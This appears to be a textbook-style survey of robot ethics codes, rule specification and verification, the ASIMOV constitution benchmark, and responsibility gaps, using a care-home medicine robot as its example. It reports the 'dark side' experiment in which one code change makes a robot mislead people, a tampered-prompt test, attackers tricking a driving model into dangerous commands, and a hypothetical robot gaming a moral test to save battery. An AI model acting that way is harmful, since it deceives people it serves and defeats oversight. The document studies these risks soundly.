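| Code | Mainly for | Force | Order of priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean charter (2007 draft) | Makers, users and robots | Draft only | None |
| British principles (2010) | Designers, makers and users | Advisory | None, but an exception for national security |
| Riek and Howard (2014) | Researchers, engineers, managers and marketers | A proposal | Respect for persons comes first, but some principles give way to design objectives |
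| European Parliament's code (2017) | Engineers, ethics committees and users | Voluntary | None |
| German driving rules (2017) | Car makers, programmers and the state | Advisory, partly law since 2021 | Human life before animals and property |
| BS 8611 (2023 edition) | Designers and managers | Voluntary guidance | Depends on the risk assessment |
| IEEE 7000 (2021) | Organisations that build systems | Voluntary | Each project decides |
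| Chinese research guidelines (2026) | Research institutions and researchers | Advisory | Safety before efficiency, on Li's reading |
| Chinese humanoid standard (planned) | Developers, makers, operators, regulators and recyclers | Mandatory once adopted | Not yet written |

In *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (2019), Jess Whittlestone and colleagues argued that people should concentrate on the tensions between principles, because agreement on the principles themselves is easy to reach. Several of the robot codes require both privacy and records that let an investigator reconstruct what the robot did, but don't mention the tension between the two. For example, a complete record of a care robot's day would show who was crying, who had visitors and who refused to take what.

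There are practical reasons not to rank the values in a code. A committee can agree on five values more easily than on their order, and an order that suits a car may not suit a care robot. *Guiding principles for General-Purpose Robots* (2025) covers machines that might do anything from hazardous industrial work to medical services, and no single ranking is likely to suit all of those jobs. The German commission could rank life above property partly because it was writing only about automated driving.

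### Two codes and a refused tablet

If a care-home resident refuses his heart tablet, Riek and Howard's code forbids a robot from forcing him to take it, because the code requires respect for his autonomy and his body. The code also requires the robot to be at least as respectful as a human, but it doesn't specify which human. A robot could tell residents the same small lies that some care workers tell and still be as respectful as the staff.

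The specific principles do not settle this. The principle on deception covers only robots controlled by a hidden person, so only the general requirement of respect counts against telling the resident that a relative has paid for his tablets. The principle on privacy is a reason to keep his refusal quiet, but only as far as reasonable design objectives allow. If the home bought the robot to make sure nobody misses a dose, notifying the nurse is the objective. The principle on reconstructing decisions requires a record of the refusal in any case, so the home still has to decide who may read it.

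An off switch creates a further problem. It lets the resident end the reminders, which seems right for a competent adult, but he can also end them when he is confused and feverish. The code makes the switch subject to the same design objectives as privacy, which leaves the designer to decide when the resident should be able to turn the robot off.

The Chinese guidelines are more helpful on what the robot may say. The resident is old, so the stricter requirements apply. "Your daughter will be so upset" looks like emotional manipulation, and the story about the relative who paid looks like improper inducement. A robot that droops its head whenever someone refuses a tablet would also be hard to defend. According to Gu, the guidelines also protect people's autonomy in making decisions, which supports accepting the refusal.

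They offer less guidance on whether the robot should call the nurse. Human control is one of the five principles, but the resident may want the robot to stop when the nurse wants it to continue. The ban on certain goals also wouldn't prevent developers from rewarding the robot for every tablet the resident swallows, even though such a reward could teach it to nag.

Under either code, the robot may not force the resident or pass itself off as a nurse, and a person must be able to stop it. None of the 15 principles or the requirements Wen lists determines how many reminders to give or who judges whether the resident is competent. A designer needs a clause more like "After a competent resident has refused twice in one evening, do not raise the matter again before the next dose. Notify the nurse only if the doctor has marked the medicine as dangerous to miss." Such a clause is useful partly because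 people can disagree with it, which they can hardly do with "respect autonomy".

### Whether codes change what people do

A code can also fail because nobody acts on it. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short stories about ethical decisions at work, on matters such as collecting users' data, reporting a problem and being honest with a customer. They told some participants to consider the ACM code when they answered. The code had no observable effect on the students' or the professionals' answers.

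This result is discouraging, but the test was narrow. The participants read a general code and answered questions about imaginary situations, with no colleagues, deadline or penalty involved. Many may already have known what they ought to do, in which case the code could not have improved their answers. A sample of 168 people could also miss a small effect. The result counts most strongly against the hope that a list of principles alone will make designers behave better. It is weaker evidence about specific rules that a manager can check, such as "keep the drugs in a locked drawer".

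Research on other workplaces suggests the same. Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño combined the results of many earlier studies in *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (2010). Once they took other influences into account, they found no detectable link between merely having a code of conduct and unethical choices, but organisations that enforced their codes had fewer such choices. Most of the studies measured only correlations, so the reason may be that well-run organisations are more likely both to enforce a code and to behave well.

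Designers may also know what is right and be unable to do it. David Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 for *It's about power* (2023). The engineers' concerns ranged from particular faults to whether a product should exist, but those who feared losing their income or visas had little room to object. A code gives these engineers something to cite when they object, but it does not replace their income if they lose their jobs for doing so.

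The process standards have had some small trials. In *RoboTED* (2020), Alan Winfield, who helped write BS 8611, and his colleagues applied ethical risk assessment to an imaginary robot teddy bear and changed its design because of the risks they found. Kathrin Bednar and Sarah Spiekermann's *The Power of Ethics* tested the IEEE 7000 approach by comparing conventional product planning with planning that used questions from the three moral theories. The questions led planners to identify a wider range of risks and possible benefits. However, Spiekermann had helped lead the work on the standard, and the study assessed only ideas for products. Nobody has yet shown that patients fare better with a robot whose makers followed either standard.

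### Whether principles are enough

The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt gave the best-known explanation of why codes might fail, in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019). He noticed that codes for AI were converging on principles much like the four of medical ethics, and asked whether an approach that works in medicine would work for AI. He found four differences between the two fields.

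Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers mostly work for companies, which have duties to shareholders, and their users may want different things. Over their profession's long history, doctors have also worked out what being a good doctor involves. Medicine has ethics committees, consent procedures and other tested ways of putting principles into practice. Doctors who do wrong can lose the right to practise, a penalty software developers usually don't face.

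In a care home, the nurse who brings a patient his tablets and the engineer who designed the home's robot may both believe in respecting patients' autonomy. The nurse has a professional duty to this patient, but the engineer has never met him. Her employer's customer is the home, which may prefer a robot that gets tablets swallowed quickly.

Mittelstadt concluded that agreement on principles may hide deep political and moral disagreement about what they require. His recommendations included licensing developers of high-risk systems as professionals and paying more attention to the ethics of companies than to those of individual engineers. Luke Munn went further in *The Uselessness of AI Ethics* (2022), calling such principles meaningless, isolated and toothless.

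Elizabeth Seger replied to this kind of criticism in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022). She granted that principles are a poor starting point for deriving design rules. In her view, they are valuable mainly because they influence the culture of AI developers by affecting what developers think they ought to care about. This influence is plausible, but slow and hard to measure. The experiment by McNamara and colleagues does not refute her view, because cultural change would take longer than filling in a questionnaire.

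Mittelstadt's word "alone" also allows for codes backed by other measures. BS 8611 and IEEE 7000 provide some of the methods he found missing. The German driving law provides accountability for a few clauses, and a mandatory Chinese standard would provide it for more. Neither these methods nor legal accountability gives an engineer a nurse's duty to the patient. A law can stop a manufacturer from selling a robot that lies to residents, but it is less able to make the manufacturer want to find out why so many residents are refusing their tablets.

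## From written clauses to tested robot behaviour

A committee can quickly agree on a clause such as "do no harm", but engineers cannot implement it until somebody specifies which harms it covers and how the robot will detect them. The engineers then have to turn the clause into instructions, make sure the instructions don't contradict each other, and test what the robot does.

### What "do no harm" leaves open

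Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023) chose this principle in *Designing robots that do no harm* because hardly anyone doubts that a health-care robot needs it. They interpreted it narrowly, to mean that a robot must not directly cause harm. Asimov's First Law also requires a robot to prevent every harm it can, but their principle does not. Even this narrow version leaves designers a lot to decide.

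Designers have to decide how far the robot's responsibility extends. A care robot that can't climb stairs cannot prevent a fall upstairs, but perhaps it should call an ambulance if it hears one. Taking on a task also extends the robot's responsibility. A surgical robot that leaves a sponge inside a patient has caused the infection that follows, even though it only failed to remove the sponge. Similarly, a robot that has taken over the evening medicine round causes harm when it skips a room, whereas a cleaning robot that passes the same room does not. Hutler and colleagues used responsibility to mean only the range of harms that designers must make the robot avoid. They were not suggesting that anyone could blame the robot.

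Designers also need a catalogue of harms, which Hutler and colleagues call a harm ontology. It would cover injuries as well as emotional, financial and cultural harms and affronts to dignity. One of the team was building such a catalogue as a network of linked facts. Software identifies the objects and people in a camera image, then links the features of each object to the vulnerabilities of each person. For example, a heart tablet on a bedside table is safe for the resident who takes it every day but dangerous for her two-year-old grandson.

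Some harms are acceptable as part of a larger task, such as a surgeon's incision, but not a nicked artery. A robot may also have no responsibility for the risks that a competent adult chooses to run, which would cover many cases where a resident refuses a tablet. But Hutler and colleagues doubted that a robot should judge whether a patient's decision is autonomous, or challenge it, even if a program can usefully advise a nurse on the same question. They wanted democratic institutions to settle some other trade-offs, such as the one between facial recognition and privacy. That trade-off arises every evening if a medicine robot identifies residents by their faces to avoid giving them each other's tablets.

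### Writing rules with "unless"

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, proposed a method for getting from broad principles to rules this specific. They call the results SLEEC rules, because the rules draw on social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. The method has five stages:

1. List the principles that matter where the robot will work. The team started with Ross's duties and added principles from law, professional guidance and local custom.
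2. Find a practical stand-in for each principle and match it to something the robot can do. For example, asking for consent can stand in for respecting autonomy, and a robot that recognises speech can ask. Each match suggests a simple rule.
3. Ask users, carers, lawyers and other experts what could go wrong if the robot followed the rule.
4. Where principles conflict, decide which matters more in that situation and add an exception beginning with "unless".
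5. Judge how the new rule affects each principle, then go back to stage 3. Stop when another exception would add no confidence.

The team's main example is a robot that helps people dress at home. The first rule is that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to. This could expose someone who is undressed, so the team added an exception for that case, in which the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. But a refusal might upset the user, so they added another exception that the robot opens the curtains if the user is highly distressed.

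The example also shows how the method can go wrong. A competent adult is normally free to stand undressed at her own window, and the privacy at stake is hers. Under the finished rule, the robot obeys her only once she is very upset. The team must write down this choice, so others can object to it, but the choice may still be a bad one. Each exception also requires the robot to detect something new. Detecting distress may require emotion recognition, and another of the team's rules requires the robot to tell users when it is using it.

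Townsend and colleagues mention a user who refuses medicine as a conflict between autonomy and preventing harm, but they do not write a rule for it. Their method might produce this one:

- When a resident refuses a tablet, accept the refusal and tell nobody,
- unless the doctor has marked the medicine as dangerous to miss, in which case tell the nurse within ten minutes,
- unless the nurse has recorded that the resident made a fully autonomous decision to stop this medicine, in which case only log the refusal.

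The first line comes from respect for autonomy. At stage 3, a doctor would object that missing some medicines can kill, which leads to the second line. A resident who has already discussed stopping his tablets would then object to a nurse arriving every evening, which leads to the third. In the next round, someone would probably ask what happens if he becomes feverish and confused. The doctor and the nurse supply the facts behind both exceptions, so the robot only has to detect the refusal.

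Townsend and colleagues do not expect anyone to finish such a list. They presented their method as a proof of concept, so it is still unknown whether robots with such rules treat people better.

### Checking rules for conflict and redundancy

Dozens of rules from lawyers, nurses and engineers can easily contradict one another, so researchers have designed a small formal language for SLEEC rules. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) describes this language, in which each rule has the form "when trigger then response". The trigger is an event, such as a refusal, and may include conditions, such as the doctor's mark on the medicine.

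*LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) presents a program that checks rules in this language. It translates them into logic and tests whether any sequence of events could satisfy them all. If none could, the program works back through the proof and highlights the rules responsible. Suppose the medicine robot has these three rules:

- Rule A: when a resident refuses a tablet marked as dangerous to miss, tell the nurse within 10 minutes.
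- Rule B: when a resident asks for privacy, tell the nurse nothing about him for four hours.
- Rule C: when a resident refuses a heart tablet marked as dangerous to miss, tell the nurse within 30 minutes.

On most evenings, the robot can obey both A and B. But if a resident asks for privacy at 8:00 pm and at 8:05 refuses a tablet that is dangerous to miss, A requires the robot to tell the nurse by 8:15, while B forbids it from telling her until midnight. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) calls this a situational conflict. If B applied after every refusal, the conflict would be vacuous, because the robot could never obey A.

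Rule C is redundant because a robot that obeys A always satisfies C. This does no harm until someone extends the limit in A to an hour and forgets about C, which would still require the robot to report heart tablets within 30 minutes. The program also checks whether the rules allow something the team fears, and whether they are so strict that the robot cannot do its job.

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) reports trying the program on nine real-world cases, one of them a deployed system with 39 rules. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes the kind of conflict that people can easily miss. A system is monitoring someone's vital signs outdoors when a new consent setting, which permits only partial tracking, takes effect. The system is not allowed to continue,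 but if it stops, it fails in its monitoring task, so the controller gets stuck.

Somebody still has to resolve such conflicts, but lawyers and nurses find the programs' raw output hard to read, so the 2025 debugging tool uses a language model to explain the conflicts to them. A robot can also use the finished rules directly. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) translates them into classical logic so that a program can work out the robot's obligations from what the robot has observed.

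But consistent rules can still be terrible. The rule "When a resident refuses a tablet, hold him down" creates no conflict unless another rule forbids force. The checker's results also apply only if the robot notices every trigger, even a tablet hidden under a pillow.

### Robots that simulate before they act

Alan Winfield's robots follow a rule about outcomes instead of a list of triggers. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a robot a simulation of itself and its surroundings. Twice a second, the robot could simulate about 30 possible movements, looking ten seconds ahead, and score the danger of each. They illustrated the idea with a robot and a person both heading for a hole, where a score of 0 means safe and 10 means fatal.

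| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Go ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the action that is least dangerous for the person. In this case it goes right and bumps into the person, because a slow collision is less dangerous for them than a fall.

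The researchers tested this with small wheeled robots in an arena about two metres across, with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. A second robot, which could not detect the hole, stood in for the person. Overhead cameras tracked the robots and a laptop ran the simulation, so the ethical robot did not have to recognise a hole or a person itself. The ethical robot intercepted the other robot every time and then continued to its own destination.

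The researchers then added another robot to stand in for a second person, at the same distance from the hole as the first. In 33 runs, the ethical robot saved one 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. In a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield (2014) explained that the ethical robot had time to save one but sometimes "dithers", because it started towards one robot, then detected the danger to the other and changed direction. The team had deliberately given it no rule for choosing, partly because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should write that rule.

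That is a sensible division of labour, but leaving the rule out affected the outcome. The robot would probably have saved somebody more often with almost any priority, even an arbitrary one such as "save the one on the left". People writing a design code face the same problem if they leave out a ranking because they cannot agree on it. A care robot that two residents call at once might then set off towards each of them in turn.

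In *Machine Ethics*, Winfield, Michael and colleagues quote a moral philosopher on these experiments, who granted that the robot can attend to one kind of moral consideration, the consequences of an act, but said this falls short of choosing the right act overall. The rule takes no account of what the person wants. A medicine robot that followed it would treat a patient's refusal of medicine like a step towards the hole, and would keep getting in the patient's way.

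### The same robot with one line changed

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, found that a similar design could easily become harmful. They used two Nao robots, one of which stood in for a person who had to choose between two buttons. Only the other, the assistant, had information about which button was correct. It predicted which button the person was heading for and simulated five actions: doing nothing, going to either button, or pointing to either button. It then calculated a score for where each of them would end up:

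q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here *d* is the distance from the wrong button. Someone standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and someone a metre away scores almost 1. A single line of code determined whose score the assistant tried to increase:

| Version | Value of an action | What the assistant did |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Person's score | Pointed to the correct button when the person headed for the wrong one |
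| Competitive | Its own score | Went to the correct button itself, whatever the person did |
| Aggressive | Minus the person's score | Pointed to the wrong button when the person headed for the correct one |

The result is in a sense unsurprising, because anyone with access to a program can make it do harm. But the helpful robot already had everything the aggressive one needed, including a prediction of what the person would do if the robot pointed. A medicine robot that can work out which explanation will reassure a resident can probably also work out which lie will frighten him. In his reply to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, published by Poulsen and colleagues, Winfield argued that ethical rules written in a few lines of code are a single point of vulnerability.

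Vanderelst and Winfield considered making robots check their rules against a secure server and shut down if the check failed. They thought this was feasible but unlikely to stop a determined designer or hacker, so they also called for legislation. A manager who means no harm might also change the robot's rules, replacing "resident's welfare" with "tablets taken".

### Constitutions in a robot's prompt

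In 2009 roboticists said they didn't build Asimov's laws into robots because the laws are in English, which nobody knew how to program. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* that language models have removed this obstacle. Designers can now put a constitution into the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers.

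In tests at Google DeepMind, researchers gave the model a prompt containing the constitution, a description of a situation, an instruction and often a picture, and asked whether the instruction violated the constitution. In one example, the instruction was for a robot chef to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model answered that this was a violation, cited the rule about fire hazards and suggested turning the stove off first.

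To measure how well this works, the researchers created the ASIMOV benchmark, a large set of questions about whether an instruction or action is undesirable. Staging thousands of accidents would be dangerous, so they started with ordinary pictures from homes and offices. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested a change that would make each scene riskier, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. Gemini then wrote several situations for the new picture, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each.

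It also wrote rules against the bad instructions, and the researchers assembled these rules into constitutions. Other questions came from American hospitals' injury reports, which Gemini turned into scenes set just before the accident, and from dilemmas in science fiction. People voted on which instructions were undesirable. The "alignment rate" is the percentage of the model's answers that matched their votes.

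The researchers also had the model amend its own rules. The model invented a case in which a rule gave a bad result, rewrote the rule to cover that case, and repeated the process. For example, Asimov's First Law might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, because surgery injures the patient. The model therefore added that the robot should minimise harm. Designers do the same thing by hand when they keep adding exceptions to a rule about closed bedrooms.

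Five rounds of this raised the alignment rate of one generated constitution of 32 rules from 68.7% to 80.6%. Both figures are averages of an ordinary test and a test in which the prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still obey its constitution. The second test imitates a model that somebody has tampered with.

| Constitution | Ordinary test | Tampered test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
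| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same rules after five rounds of amendment | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules after ten rounds | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's three laws after ten rounds | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Hippocratic Oath | 85.6% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Nine principles from Anthropic | 86.4% | 69.8% | 78.1% |

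The amendments helped most in the tampered test. In the ordinary test, the original 32 rules did worse than no constitution, and the amended ones did only about three points better. The comparison with no constitution is rough, because the model without one was asked a vaguer question, whether an instruction was undesirable.

The human-written constitutions did surprisingly well. Asimov's laws beat the 32 generated rules before the model amended those rules, but not after. Asimov's laws did worse when the model amended them. Anthropic's principles did better than Asimov's laws, but not as well as the best generated constitutions.

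A constitution of only the words "Do no harm" scored 86.3% in the ordinary test, almost the same as the amended 32 rules. The model filled the gaps in the phrase with what it had learned about harm in training, so the score does not refute Hutler and colleagues' point about how much the phrase leaves open. Sermanet and colleagues warn that such short constitutions depend heavily on the model's good sense, which the tampered test removes.

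Longer constitutions performed better in that test, but the best one has about 300,000 characters, as many as a short novel. Few care-home managers would read it, although they would need to because the generated rules include oddities such as a ban on touching door handles without adult supervision. In a live demonstration, the model also flagged cutting a banana as a problem because its rules protected fragile items.

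All these figures date from early 2025 and do not show how well current robots would do, because far more capable models have since replaced Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google DeepMind released an upgraded benchmark with video questions in September 2025, alongside its Gemini Robotics 1.5 models.

Sermanet and colleagues also suggest using a separate model to check each command before the robot carries it out. They tested this on seven driving situations in which attackers had tricked the main model into giving a dangerous command, such as driving into a pedestrian. With some constitutions, the second model caught all seven. It also did so without a constitution when the researchers prompted it to reason first and reminded it that the situation was real. An independent check therefore seems useful whatever rules it applies, though seven cases are too few to show how reliable it would be.

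### The moral Turing test

ASIMOV tests whether a model recognises bad instructions, which is only part of behaving well. A robot may correctly answer that it should not spill hot tea on a resident but still spill it. A broader test would compare the robot's conduct with a person's.

Allen, Varner and Zinser outlined the comparative moral Turing test in 2000. A judge reads paired descriptions of morally significant acts, one by a human and one by a machine, and decides which act in each pair is less moral. The machine passes if the judge picks the human's act more often.

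Its authors doubted that human conduct is a high enough standard for a machine. Counting how many comparisons a robot wins can also hide a serious failure. A robot could win 99 out of 100 by being patient and polite, and force a tablet into somebody's mouth in the last one.

Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued in 2016 against any moral Turing test. Winfield and colleagues report that one of their objections was that such tests treat the machine as a black box, assessing its decisions but not its reasoning. The same objection applies to the Andersons' Ethical Turing Test. A robot might accept every patient's refusal because accepting ends the visit sooner and saves its battery. If all the test patients are competent, the robot gets a perfect score, but it would abandon a confused patient just as quickly.

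Better questions can partly answer this objection. To make some ASIMOV questions harder, the researchers had a model add a fact that should reverse the answer. Testers could do the same with refusals by staging one, repeating it with the doctor's mark on the medicine, and then repeating it again with the nurse's record that the patient has decided to stop taking it. A robot that changes its response each time is at least reacting to the right facts, while one that is only saving its battery would fail at the second step.

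### What a proof can establish

Arnold and Scheutz preferred verification, which examines how the machine reaches its decisions. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes verification from specification and validation. Specification states what the system should do, verification checks that the system does it, and validation finds out whether this is what people want.

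A specification for the medicine robot might require it to tell the nurse within ten minutes whenever a resident refuses a tablet that is dangerous to miss. Engineers could verify that it does so with model checking, in which a program examines every possible run of the system, or of a model of it. If the robot could get stuck charging its battery for 20 minutes before it sent the message, the checker would find that sequence even if it had never occurred in a test. To validate the rule, the care home would have to ask residents, nurses and doctors whether they want such messages.

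Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied this method to Winfield's design. They built a model of the part that compares outcomes and proved that this part chooses actions that keep people out of danger when it can. But the robot's performance still depends on the simulator that predicts those outcomes. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a person will stop at the edge of the hole, the robot may let her fall even though the proof still holds.

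Their language for ranking outcomes could place harm to people above harm to the robot, but it could not make an exception when the robot faced destruction and the person faced only a minor nuisance.

Learned models are much harder to verify. Charisi and colleagues thought their opacity would probably make them unsuitable for critical systems. Designers who use one anyway can put a simpler program between the model and the robot's motors and verify that program. They might prove that the arm never presses on a person's face, whatever the model outputs, provided the sensors detect the face. They cannot prove in the same way that the model will recognise a muttered "leave it there" as a refusal, so they have to test this with many different people.

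### Agreeing with people and being right

The alignment rate in ASIMOV measures agreement with the people who voted, who may be wrong or may disagree with the people the robot will serve. In another part of the live demonstration, the model objected to cutting an egg because its constitution had a rule against harming living things. Sermanet and colleagues first listed this as a failure, then noted that it is a moral judgment on which people differ, and a vegan resident, for example, might also object.

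A benchmark also usually counts every mistake equally. A score of 86.7% means that the model disagreed with the voters on roughly one question in eight. The score would be the same if those mistakes were all about bananas, which would be tolerable, or about knives and hands, which would be alarming. A care home would want to see the individual mistakes and have its own residents and staff judge the cases that matter there.

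Tests before a robot goes on sale cannot cover everything that happens in a bedroom. Winfield and colleagues therefore propose a probationary period for robots that reason about ethics, during which people review every ethical decision the robot makes. The panel of users, ethicists, lawyers and members of the public who examined the robot's rules could do this review. In a care home, the review should also include residents' refusals that the robot failed to notice. Those won't be in its records, so somebody will have to check the residents' rooms for signs of them, including under the pillows.

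## Who answers for what a robot does

Suppose a care home's medicine robot has to alert the nurse whenever a resident refuses a tablet that is dangerous to miss. The robot learns from how nurses respond. They dismiss most of its alerts about one resident because he usually changes his mind within the hour, so the robot gradually stops sending them. Then he gets an infection, becomes confused and refuses his heart tablet four evenings in a row. The robot does not alert anyone. He ends up in hospital with heart failure, and his family asks who is responsible.

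### What "responsible" can mean

The family's question has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished some of them in a 1968 list, which *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) adapts to machines.

Causal responsibility means only that something brought the harm about, and it doesn't imply blame. The robot is causally responsible for the missing alerts in the same way that a burst pipe is responsible for a flood. Role responsibility comes with a job. The nurse on duty is responsible for her residents' medicines even when nothing goes wrong. Moral responsibility, as most of this debate uses the term, means deserving blame. Legal responsibility means that a court can punish someone or order them to pay, and it does not always require blame. For example, an employer often has to pay for harm caused by a careless employee.

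The robot's manufacturer might therefore owe the family money even if none of its engineers deserves blame, and a designer who does deserve blame might owe the family nothing.

### How the responsibility gap arises

A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm and no person seems to meet the conditions for being responsible. The term comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which starts from two conditions for blame. The control condition is that the person could choose freely between alternatives, so a nurse kept out of the room by a jammed door does not meet it. The person must also have known the relevant facts, and a nurse who gives the wrong tablet because the pharmacy mislabelled the box fails this knowledge condition.

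With ordinary machines, somebody usually meets these conditions. Matthias gave the example of a candle. If it burns normally and sets the house on fire, the person who lit it is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If it explodes, the maker is responsible. The maker of a machine in effect transfers control to the user by stating in the manual how the machine will behave.

Matthias argued that a machine that learns while in use has no such manual. His argument runs roughly as follows:

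1. A person deserves blame for what a machine does only if they could predict and control it well enough.
2. A learning machine changes its behaviour in response to people and places that its makers never see.
3. So its makers cannot predict or control some of what it does.
4. Its operators often cannot either, because the machine has more information than they do or works too fast for them.
5. So nobody deserves blame for those actions.

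In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors along the way. Matthias also considered having an expert check every decision, but thought this would often defeat the purpose, as with a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places that have no pathologist. A care home that buys a robot because it is short of nurses would have much the same problem.

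In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) reached a similar conclusion about war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and asked who should stand trial. The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could choose wrong targets. If it is really autonomous, they could not control its choices, just as parents do not control grown children. The commander ordered its deployment but did not choose the target. Trying the machine would make sense only if it could be punished, and Sparrow thought that required it to be able to suffer in a way that moves us. But destroying a machine that could suffer like this would, he argued, be as serious as the death of a human soldier, which would remove the reason for sending machines to war.

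Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but not mature enough to be blamed themselves. He thought that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, because anything less treats the enemy like vermin. He also thought it would be unfair for an army to blame the commander, and concluded that using such weapons is unethical.

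Matthias's argument is the greater threat to the care home, because it applies to any machine that nobody can predict. Sparrow's applies only to machines that choose their own ends, which a robot that has learned to send fewer alerts hardly does. He accepted that a merely unpredictable weapon may be enough like long-range artillery for the commander who fires it to take responsibility for what it hits.

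### Replies to the argument

The first premise in Matthias's argument is too strong if it means that someone must predict the particular harm. A drunk driver cannot predict whether he will hit anyone, but he still deserves blame because he knew the danger. The robot's designers could not have known that this man would become confused that week, but they could easily have known that nurses dismiss alerts, that a robot learning from dismissals will send fewer, and that it will eventually fail to send one that matters.

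Matthias considered something close to this reply in a footnote. He granted that a manufacturer may know how often its lifts perform badly, but thought that a statistic does not guarantee against errors and so does not help to assign responsibility. That seems wrong, because whether someone is reckless or careful depends on what they know about the risk. He also allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without advertising their dangers. He treated this as a separate matter, but it may be the main one for the family of someone in the care home.

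The reply has a limit, because taking a risk is not always wrong. If the designers tested the robot thoroughly and it misses far fewer refusals than nurses did, they may have knowingly accepted a reasonable risk and deserve no blame when it fails. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller think it is acceptable that nobody is to blame in such cases. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everybody took proper precautions, and society tolerates this. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci explain their view, makers must reduce both the total risk and the risk to each person, and keep failures as rare as is technically feasible. If they do, a harm that is nobody's fault does not wrong the people it affects.

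Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes an answer to the hardest question, which is what reasonable care means for learning machines. Engineers know what it means for a bridge, but its meaning for these machines is still disputed.

Another reply is that people can accept responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every action in a war, but think he overlooked "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees beforehand to answer for whatever the robots do. A care home's director could sign such an undertaking before the robot starts work.

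This works well for the duties to explain and to pay, and it gives the director a strong reason to ask for better tests. It works less well for blame, because agreeing to take the blame for something does not make a person guilty of it. Whoever signs should also have the power to withdraw the robot, because a junior nurse required to sign as a condition of her job would bear the consequences of decisions she cannot influence.

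Finally, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people have run several gaps together.

| Gap | What is missing | How it might appear in the care home |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | The designer, the manager and the nurse each have a fair excuse |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the decision to others | The nurse cannot tell the family why the alerts stopped |
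| Public accountability | Officials who can explain themselves to the public | An inspector cannot get the data from the manufacturer |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties and are able and willing to fulfil them | Engineers regard residents' safety as the home's business |

Matthias wrote mainly about the gap in culpability. The other gaps can arise even when a robot doesn't learn. If a manufacturer keeps its software secret, for example, a nurse may be unable to explain the behaviour of a robot that follows fixed rules. The gaps also need different remedies. A good log would let the nurse answer the family's questions, but it would not make anyone culpable, and it would do little to make engineers think about the residents. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are wary of relying on a single technical or legal fix. They favour designing for "meaningful human control", which means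 that the whole system, including its staff, responds to the relevant human reasons and abilities.

### Many hands

The robot had many makers and users, and each may have done only a little wrong. An engineer let it learn from dismissed alerts. A tester tried it for two weeks, which was too short for the alerts to fade. A manager cut the night shift, and nurses cleared alerts quickly because they were busy. Political theorists call this "the problem of many hands". It is older than AI, since government departments and large companies can also do harm for which no member seems at fault. Machine learning involves more people, such as those who supply the training data, and makes it harder to find out what each person contributed.

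A group of computing professionals, engineers and ethicists wrote five rules partly in answer to this problem. Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2017), in *Self-Driving Cars*, applied them to vehicles. In short, they are:

- people who design, develop or deploy a computing artifact are morally responsible for it and for its foreseeable effects, together with those who knowingly use it;
- the involvement of more people does not reduce anyone's responsibility;
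- people who knowingly use an artifact are responsible for that use;
- people can do any of this responsibly only if they make a reasonable effort to consider the people, institutions and other technology around the artifact;
- people who design, develop, deploy, promote or evaluate an artifact should not deceive users about it or its foreseeable effects.

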